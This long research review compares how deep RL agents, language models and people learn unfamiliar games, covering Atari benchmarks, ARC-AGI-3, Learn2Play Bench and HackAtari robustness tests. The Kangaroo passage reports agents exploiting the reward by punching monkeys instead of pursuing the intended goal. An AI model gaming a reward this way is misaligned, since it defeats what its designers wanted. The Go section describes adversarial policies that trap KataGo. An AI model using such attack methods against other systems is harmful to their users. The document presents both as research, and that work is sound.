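Progress since then has been slower. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and Kang, 2025) got the best result among agents that learn a world model but don't search with it. It combines four known improvements, one of which rewards the agent for reducing its own uncertainty. This reward helped even with only two hours of experience. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a median of 105%. Its method checks value estimates across several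 networks and resets a layer only when a few of its weights grow far larger than the rest. This beats BBF's median but not that of either EfficientZero program, both of which the paper leaves out of its comparison.

In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their value estimates. With a quarter of BBF's usual updates, this raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all runs) from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. A single network with roughly as many weights as the five together scored 72% and took 14 times as much computation as BBF.

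### DreamerV3 and the Minecraft diamond

Experts usually have to retune a deep RL program's settings when moving it to a new kind of task, such as from video games to robots. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which used a single set of settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes.

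DreamerV3 has three networks, called the world model, the actor and the critic. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will end. The actor and critic train entirely on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, and the critic estimates the rewards that would follow the last step. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without searching ahead.

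Much of the work went into keeping training stable when the size of rewards varies greatly between tasks. For example, the program predicts symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1) instead of some raw numbers. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 10,000 becomes 9.2, so large numbers no longer dominate training.

On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 scores well below the specialised programs. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists its mean score as 125%, compared with 93% for the paper's new method, which does not plan with a world model. DreamerV3's advantage grows with more data. At 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives mean scores of 25% for DQN, 108% for Rainbow and 374% for DreamerV3.

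DreamerV3's best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table, a wooden pickaxe and then better tools, and dig deep underground. Earlier programs had learned to do this from recordings of human players or from a sequence of lessons that researchers designed. DreamerV3 was the first to learn it from random weights without either kind of help. According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, it needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes.

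DreamerV3 took nine days to learn Minecraft, while the half-hour figure is for a person who already knows the game. A fairer comparison would use someone who had never played, though even that person would already know what trees and tools are. DreamerV3 also had help from rewards at each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond. If only the diamond had earned a reward, the agent would have had to complete the whole chain by luck before receiving any.

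### What an average score can conceal

A few games can account for most of a high mean. EfficientZero V2 scores 1,383% in Breakout and 1,244% in Demon Attack, and these two games plus Asterix, Krull and Boxing supply about three quarters of its total across all 26 games. It beats the human reference in 15 games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it scores 0 points, compared with 29.6 for the human reference. In Private Eye it scores 99.8, compared with 69,571.

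The median, by contrast, is the average of the 13th and 14th best scores across the 26 games, so an agent could score zero in its 12 worst games without changing it. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. The 2026 method with several networks beats BBF on the median but has a much lower mean, 180% against 225%. The interquartile mean is a compromise, but it too ignores the worst quarter of runs, which matter most to critics who say deep RL agents lack general ability.

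The human scores used as a reference are not very demanding. They come from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN, in which a professional tester had about two hours of practice per game. Researchers still use these scores, as in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2023) argues that "superhuman" results measured this way underrate what people can do, and proposes human world records as the standard. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some agents with practically unlimited play average more than 10,000% of the tester's score but are still far below the records. World records are suitable for studying the limits of skill, but the tester is a better comparison for the first two hours of learning, even though one person is a small sample.

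The choice of games also favors the agents, because the 26 games leave out those that require advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on the 29 other games in the standard set and found them significantly harder. But BBF roughly matched DQN on both groups while playing 500 times less, so they found no sign that they had tuned it to the easier games. They also noted that no agent had reached human level in all 26 games without far more than two hours of data.

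Finally, the test measures frames of play but not computing. EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours on 512 processor cores and four graphics chips to learn from less than two hours of play. BBF trains for ten hours on half a graphics chip. These programs need less data partly because they do more computing per frame, but that isn't the whole explanation. BBF makes about 800,000 updates in total, compared with DQN's 12.5 million, although each BBF update trains a far larger network. Using more computing to save data makes sense for a robot or a medical trial, where data costs more than computing.

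Benchmark progress refutes the strongest version of Irpan's complaint, that deep RL needs weeks of play to match a human tester's score on a typical Atari game. This progress is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each agent learns only one game, starting from scratch.

### Reward after pretraining

Irpan listed the possibility of using reinforcement learning only to finish training a network that had already learned by other means, as the first version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe a successor to DreamerV3 that gets most of its knowledge from unlabeled video and then practises inside its world model. It found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Language models are the most important case of this approach, and the one defenders of reinforcement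 learning now rely on most.

A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, starts as a pretrained language model. Its developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to one problem and 4 are correct. Each correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The training rule makes the words of the correct solutions more probable, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to 0.25. This is the policy-gradient method with the group's average reward as the baseline, and it doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason.

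In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training a large pretrained model by reward, without giving it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition for high-school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it went back to check its own steps more often. Critics asked whether the model had learned something new or had only become more reliable at what it could already do.

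In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether reward training lets language models solve problems they couldn't solve before. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the reward-trained models did clearly better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. A pretrained model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries, for example, will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ is about 99%). Reward training might raise that 2% to 60%, which is a large practical gain, but the model could already solve the problem. The team concluded that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and sometimes makes it lose others.

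Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds is less reliable when the answers are short enough to guess. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. However, Yue and colleagues read some of the rare successes and found that most of those problems had at least one soundly reasoned solution. Another objection is that a model that is right once in 256 tries, and can't tell which try was right, has not solved the problem in any ordinary sense. That objection is relevant to what the model can do, but not to where its knowledge came from.

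The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a pretrained model with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from habits the model already had. The effect often vanished in other families of models.

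Longer training and more controlled tasks provided evidence on the other side. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of problems, and it learned to solve some types of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it got. Those failures don't prove that the original model had no chance of success, but a chance too small to show up in any practical number of attempts hardly counts as an ability.

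The training rule helps explain why both sides can find supporting evidence. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, each one scores the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so pretraining determines where learning can start. But as the model improves on problems it sometimes solves, it can start to solve harder ones and learn from those too. Short training on problems near the model's level would look like drawing out an existing ability, while long training on problems of graded difficulty could take the model well beyond it.

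In a 2025 experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. They first taught a model what each function does, then rewarded it for correctly solving problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not practised together, and it also improved on longer chains than any in its reward training. Reward training had therefore added a skill the model lacked, although the model had already learned the individual functions.

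## Experiments in which people and machines learn the same unfamiliar games

The human scores on Atari benchmarks come from a tester who had already practised for two hours, so they show little about how people start learning a game. Several research teams have instead given people and machines the same unfamiliar game and compared how they learn it from the first move.

### What people bring to a new game

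In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues at MIT and Harvard had volunteers play several Atari games for 15 minutes each. They played well within minutes, while the deep RL agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. The team then varied what people knew before they played Frostbite, in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. Reading the manual or watching an expert for two minutes helped volunteers play better from the start. Blurring the pictures, so that a bear no longer looked like a bear, made little difference.

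Brenden Lake and colleagues used Frostbite as a main example in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, also from 2017. After 38 days of play, DQN scored less than a tenth of what the human tester did. Lake and colleagues argued that people start with some intuitive physics (objects persist and don't pass through each other) and some intuitive psychology (creatures have goals), which they use to build a causal model, an account of what causes what. Someone who has worked out Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score or beat a friend by a few points, because a causal model works for any goal. DQN stores only how much reward each action tends to bring, so it would have to train again for each new goal. Lake and colleagues left open whether the starting knowledge comes from evolution or infancy, but argued that a learner needs it before the new task begins.

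In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much people's prior knowledge helps them learn a new game. Online volunteers played a small platform game in which they had to fetch a key, avoid enemies and spikes, and reach a goal. Different groups played versions with the same rules and layout but different pictures. People took about 1.8 minutes to finish the ordinary version. When plain colored blocks replaced the recognizable key, ladder and enemies, the time more than doubled. It rose to more than 20 minutes when the team also disguised which parts of the screen were objects, made identical things look different, and hid what a player could climb or stand on. Knowing that the world contains objects, and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

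A deep RL agent with a bonus for curiosity needed about four million actions to learn the original game, which is 37 hours at 30 actions a second. Replacing the recognisable pictures hardly affected the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. People were therefore more than 1,000 times faster than the agent on the ordinary game and still about 100 times faster on the disguised one. Even the remaining gap doesn't measure learning ability alone, because players of the disguised game still knew that arrow keys move a character and that a game can be won.

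### A program that builds theories

In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues turned Lake's proposal into a program called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent).

1. It receives the screen as a list of objects with positions and colors, not as pixels.
2. It considers many possible theories of the game. A theory specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing.
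3. After each step it raises the probability of theories that predicted what happened and lowers the probability of the others.
4. It sets itself exploratory goals, such as touching a kind of object it has never touched.
5. It plans by simulating the likeliest theory.

The team tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 Atari-style games. EMPA learned about as quickly as people, while deep RL agents, including Rainbow, usually needed several orders of magnitude more play.

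However, EMPA built its theories from much the same object types and collision rules that the experimenters had used to write the games, so the right theory was among its candidates from the start. EMPA's results show that a learner with the right concepts and a good way of exploring can match people, but they don't show where the concepts could come from. They are good evidence for Lake's account of fast learning, but only weak evidence that engineers have to build the concepts in by hand.

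### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose founders include the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and described the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for the next move, so reflexes don't matter. An easy opening level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

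The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They kept objects, simple geometry, intuitive physics and characters that pursue goals. They therefore removed what the pictures mean but kept the regularities that helped people most in Dubey's experiment. The games are new but suited to the human mind, and the designers also revised or dropped those that too few people could finish.

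The score depends on how many actions the machine takes as well as whether it wins. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine finishes it in *a* actions, the level is worth (*h*/*a*)², with a small capped bonus for beating the person. A machine that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Because the ratio is squared, slow trial and error earns almost nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which sum to 15. A machine that matches the person on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

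To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game and no instructions. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for scoring. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Overall, people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline for each level is the median of those who completed it, so a typical person would score well below 100%.

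At launch, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score on the private games had reached 7.78% by July. Scores were low partly because of the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the model's visible replies, so the model loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept that reasoning and condensed long conversations.

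Zeng and colleagues also changed the procedure, using a harness that has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. This is close to EMPA's method. With unchanged weights, Claude models reached 99% on the public games. But harnesses can also contain human insight. Researchers at Duke University built one while studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on the game that only two of 14 people had finished.

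### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with the memory features that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

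Memory affected Astra's scores more than how much it reasoned before each move. With the memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% without them. The scores with memory are fairer to compare with people's, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

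Astra kept notes on each game in shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effects of each control, and sequences of planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for fighting and for the routes of moving guards, and compared its predictions with what it saw. These are the causal models that Lake and colleagues described, but no engineer had given Astra a vocabulary for them.

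Later models have matched the result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, with the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%. The foundation is now preparing a successor that will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Some other recent models still score very low. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solves 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, but gets only 2.55% on the games. A model that can infer a rule from examples evidently can't always discover one by acting, although the choice of harness may explain part of the gap.

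These results refute the claim that machines can't adapt quickly to an unfamiliar task, at least for tasks of this kind. The foundation points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and doesn't call Astra generally intelligent. The efficiency is also only in the number of actions taken. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its volunteers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. As with EfficientZero on Atari, the machine made up for limited experience with a lot of computing.

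These results offer little support for from-scratch deep RL. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't separate their contributions. Measuring what reinforcement learning added would require testing the model on the same unseen games before and after that stage of training. A 2025 preview contest with three hidden games was a closer test of learning by reward. The winner, a small convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%. The foundation described it as an informed search that might hit on a winning combination by chance. The games and the scoring have changed since, so that score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

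Astra's learning during a game also differs from textbook reinforcement learning. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, so no TD error or policy gradient adjusts them. Only the text and reasoning it carries from move to move change. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns this way, using an open language model without internet access. The model tests hypotheses in short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts into files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest without adjusting any weights on the test games. Reinforcement learning may well have helped to produce models that learn like this, and Frieder used it to refine one of the submitted systems. But the success of such models isn't evidence that people learn a new game by updating stored values.

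Another possible explanation is that developers train their models on many similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier tests. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning used ARC's usual number-to-color code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Results on games from another source are a useful check.

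### Learning over repeated attempts

In October 2026, Li, Qiu and colleagues reported such a check in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with newly invented hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players got five attempts at each game, or ten at the hardest five, and could carry experience from one attempt to the next. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface. The table gives scores as a percentage of each game's reference score, which for most games is the best possible score. OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a language model run commands and keep files.

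| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat the best agents. However, their figure for the best people takes the highest scorer out of 21 to 30 students in each game, so it can combine up to 20 different students, while each agent's figure is an average over three runs. The average student scored below every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, and improved less than half as much as Astra did. The agents could also write code, which the students weren't allowed to do. In a game about predicting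 the output of a hidden machine, successful agents wrote small programs to work out its rules. The two highest-scoring students in that game had almost stopped testing the machine by their last attempts.

The records of play suggest that students and agents play differently. Li and colleagues compared the three best students in each game with agents running Opus 5, using games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next. Successive attempts were more alike for the agents (a similarity of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the students (0.54). After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents in 52 of 238 (22%). These results fit the idea that people try new strategies while agents repeat what works. However, the gap in comebacks could be chance, since there were only 39 student cases, and picking students for their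 high scores was bound to favor people who had made a comeback.

Individual runs show more clearly how an agent's learning goes wrong. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination, failed, and wrote itself a rule against all combinations of that kind, which excluded a recipe that would have worked. In another game, the player poisons a king by choosing dishes he will accept. In several attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the dish at the top of the menu at all three banquets, although the menu changed each time. Stronger models worked out which flavors the king disliked and used that knowledge on new menus. Changing the characters and layouts between attempts slowed Claude Opus 5's improvement only slightly, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt, but slowed Claude Sonnet 5's by more than half, from 4.9 to 2.2.

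The students and the agents therefore have different strengths despite their similar scores. The agents carry out long plans and calculations more reliably, while the best students are quicker to find a strategy nobody has tried. Anyone using these models as a scientific account of human learning would have to explain that difference as well as the scores.

### How to count experience

The learners in this section brought very different knowledge and experience to a new game, so comparisons of their learning speed depend on when the counting starts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to the learner's prior knowledge and experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score covers only a player's actions in the game. The games leave out language and culture to keep earlier knowledge from helping, but this can't fully succeed. Astra's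 shorthand and search programs look like the work of a system trained on a great deal of mathematics and code.

| Learner | What it starts with | Experience of the game itself | What changes during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | evolution, childhood, perhaps other games | minutes | memory, including changes in synapses |
| DQN | the network's design and its settings | 926 hours | weights |
| EMPA | objects and a vocabulary for rules | minutes | probabilities of theories |
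| GPT-6 Astra | pretraining and reinforcement learning on other material | usually fewer actions than a person | notes and retained reasoning |

Whether a child or a language model has received more data depends on the unit, and neither words nor bytes are a good measure of how much a learner knows. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 30 million by the age of four, while a model trained on 10¹³ words or word fragments has had more than 300,000 times as much. Yann LeCun counts bytes instead and finds that the child has received more. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at his estimate of 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. A text collection of 10¹³ fragments holds about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly a fiftieth as much. LeCun's count favors the child because successive moments of vision are nearly identical,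 while the word count leaves out everything the child sees and touches.

Evolution is harder still to count, but there is a limit on how much it can pass on. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *A Critique of Pure Learning* in 2019 and called the limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need

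10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even if it encoded nothing but the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has no such problem. Its 302 neurons have around 7,000 connections, at 9 bits each, and a list of them would take some 63,000 bits out of the 200 million in its genome.

Zador argued that people need not learn nearly everything, because the genome can pass on a great deal in compressed form. It must do so in the many animals that walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, with little time to learn. A rule for building circuits, such as "connect to neighbors of this type", takes few bits and can determine billions of connections. Because the genome is small, innate wiring cannot be very arbitrary, but it can still be useful. Zador suggested that this limit may even favor simple, general circuits over ones that fit a particular environment too closely.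 He later tested the idea with Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues by training a small artificial network to generate the weights of a much larger one. They found that they could compress several standard designs by orders of magnitude. In some cases the large network, without any training of its own, performed nearly as well as a fully trained one.

This suggests that the common analogy between pretraining and evolution is loose. The open model in Frieder's system has 176 billion parameters. Even at three bits each, they would take up 5.3 × 10¹¹ bits, nearly 90 times the capacity of the genome. Pretraining can store facts, phrases and whole programs, whereas evolution can pass on only a compact plan for a brain that will learn the rest. A pretrained model is more like a widely read adult than a newborn, so a fair human comparison for Astra is an educated adult, which is roughly whom the foundation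 tested. A network with random weights has no counterpart among animals, since even a newborn has circuits that evolution shaped.

How much of the earlier experience should count depends on the question. An engineer who wants a machine to handle many new tasks can reuse the same pretraining for all of them, so only the extra experience needed for each new task matters. DQN learned each of 57 Atari games from scratch, taking 926 hours per game, or about six years in total, and a 58th game would have taken another 926 hours. By this measure, Astra's approach is far ahead. A psychologist who wants to know how a child comes to understand objects and goals needs to explain the earlier experience, and a model that got its concepts from trillions of words that people had already written can't stand in for a child who had to acquire them without reading.

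## Tests that change a task after training

People who know a game can usually still play it after its colors change or an opponent becomes lazier. Standard Atari benchmarks don't test whether agents can do the same, because they score each agent on the game it trained on. Researchers test this by training an agent, freezing its weights, altering the game and measuring the score again.

### The wrong paddle

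In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball past each other. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents exploit this. Their agent receives a list of objects instead of pixels and computes relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to play from these relations, and the team then converts it into a decision tree that a person can read. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the more reliable guide. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut, because it works in training only through an accidental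 regularity there.

The team then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent with the tree fell to the level of random play, as did ordinary deep networks, including some trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method). Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles, which made the networks appear to understand the game. Such maps show which objects affect a network's choice but not how the network uses them.

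When the team deleted the opponent from the inputs, the agent learned to play well with or without the opponent visible. The ball therefore provides enough information to play well. But in the normal game, following the opponent's paddle earns almost the same reward as following the ball, so training on that game alone gives an agent no incentive to prefer the ball.

### Easier games, lower scores

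Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts in many more games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory as it runs. In the Pong variation, it holds the opponent's paddle still while the ball moves towards the agent.

Most earlier tests made games harder. People also do worse at harder games, so a lower score doesn't prove that an agent learned the wrong thing. Delfosse and colleagues therefore mostly chose changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. If people's scores don't fall but an agent's collapse, difficulty can't explain the agent's drop.

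The team tested DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once and uses a larger network. These agents had trained on 200 million frames per game. The tests covered 17 games with about 30 variations, and also included several agents that receive information about objects. DQN, its descendants and PPO lost between 100 and 140 percentage points of human-normalised score, measured against an expert tester, while IMPALA lost about 50.

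For comparison, the team recruited 128 people online (the paper gives 134 and 160 in other places) and assigned each one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which got a new maze. The table shows scores before and after the change in seven games.

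| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
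| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The people adapted better than the agents but didn't necessarily play better. The study reports the change in each player's margin over random play. In Pong, where random play scores about −20.6, the people's margin grew from 5.4 points to 8.4 (up 55%), while PPO's shrank from 38.6 to 5.6 (down 85%). Both were losing heavily after the change. The people also had 15 minutes to learn the new version and had more practice by then, whereas the agents' weights were frozen.

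IMPALA stayed above the expert's level on average across the variations, but it lost more than half its margin in 10 of the 15 games and scored zero in several. Its network and training method both differ from those of the other agents, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

Agents that receive objects instead of pixels also lost less. The decision-tree agents lost only about 20 percentage points, although some of them already scored low before the change. In Kangaroo, they scored zero both before and after it.

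Kangaroo also shows that a collapse in score doesn't always reveal a shortcut. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so deep RL agents learn to stay there and punch. Removing the monkeys removes their main source of reward. The zero therefore reflects what the game rewarded and doesn't imply that the agents failed to perceive the game. In their 2024 work on Pong, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and their agent then completed the level.

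In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt at least 45 Atari games to run on graphics chips and tested agents on 15 of them. PPO agents again scored lower on most modifications, including some that simplified the game or changed only its appearance. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications alter the goal or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately.

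### Altered Breakout and beaten Go programs

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) changed Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They compared A3C, a leading deep RL method of the time, with a program that learns small cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick. The program plans by reasoning backwards from a reward to the actions that would cause it.

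With the paddle a few pixels higher, the rule-learning program averaged 41 points and A3C averaged 0.6. The rule-learning program had averaged 36 in the standard game, but the study gives no standard-game score for A3C, so we can't tell how far its score fell. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the rule-learning program averaged 35 and A3C averaged 10. Giving A3C the same information about objects raised its score with the moved paddle to 11 but didn't help with the wall. The rule-learning program had a large advantage because the team supplied it with every object and its parts, and the games were deterministic and free of visual noise. The experiment shows that a learner with the right description of a game can transfer its knowledge, but not how to obtain that description from pixels.

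Go programs faced a harsher test, an opponent trained to find their weaknesses. KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, learns like AlphaZero by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker was trained with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo and won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs.

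Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started some of its practice games from positions containing the trap. The old attacker stopped winning, but further training against the new network brought its win rate back up to 92%.
- The team trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final version beat every attacker from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, with less than 5% of its training computation, won 81% of games.
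- The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It fell for the same trap.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays opponents of its own strength may never explore the positions that expose it. Beginners learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation, so KataGo's evaluation of the board lacks something simple. However, the win rates don't show that people have no comparable weaknesses, because nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a human champion.

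### Letting the agent go on learning

Defenders of deep reinforcement learning can object that these tests freeze the agent's weights, whereas a person who loses to a trick can learn from it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) partly supports them. PPO agents trained on normal Pong scored −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1. The network could therefore represent a good strategy, but the training took 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play.

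Retraining didn't help in some games. PPO scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies and in Donkey Kong without barrels, even when it trained on those versions from the start. People who had practised only the originals averaged 12,200 in the first and 50,000 in the second. A person already knows that a captive is there to be rescued, but an agent that explores at random may never stumble on a reward in an empty level, which can make that level harder for it than a dangerous one.

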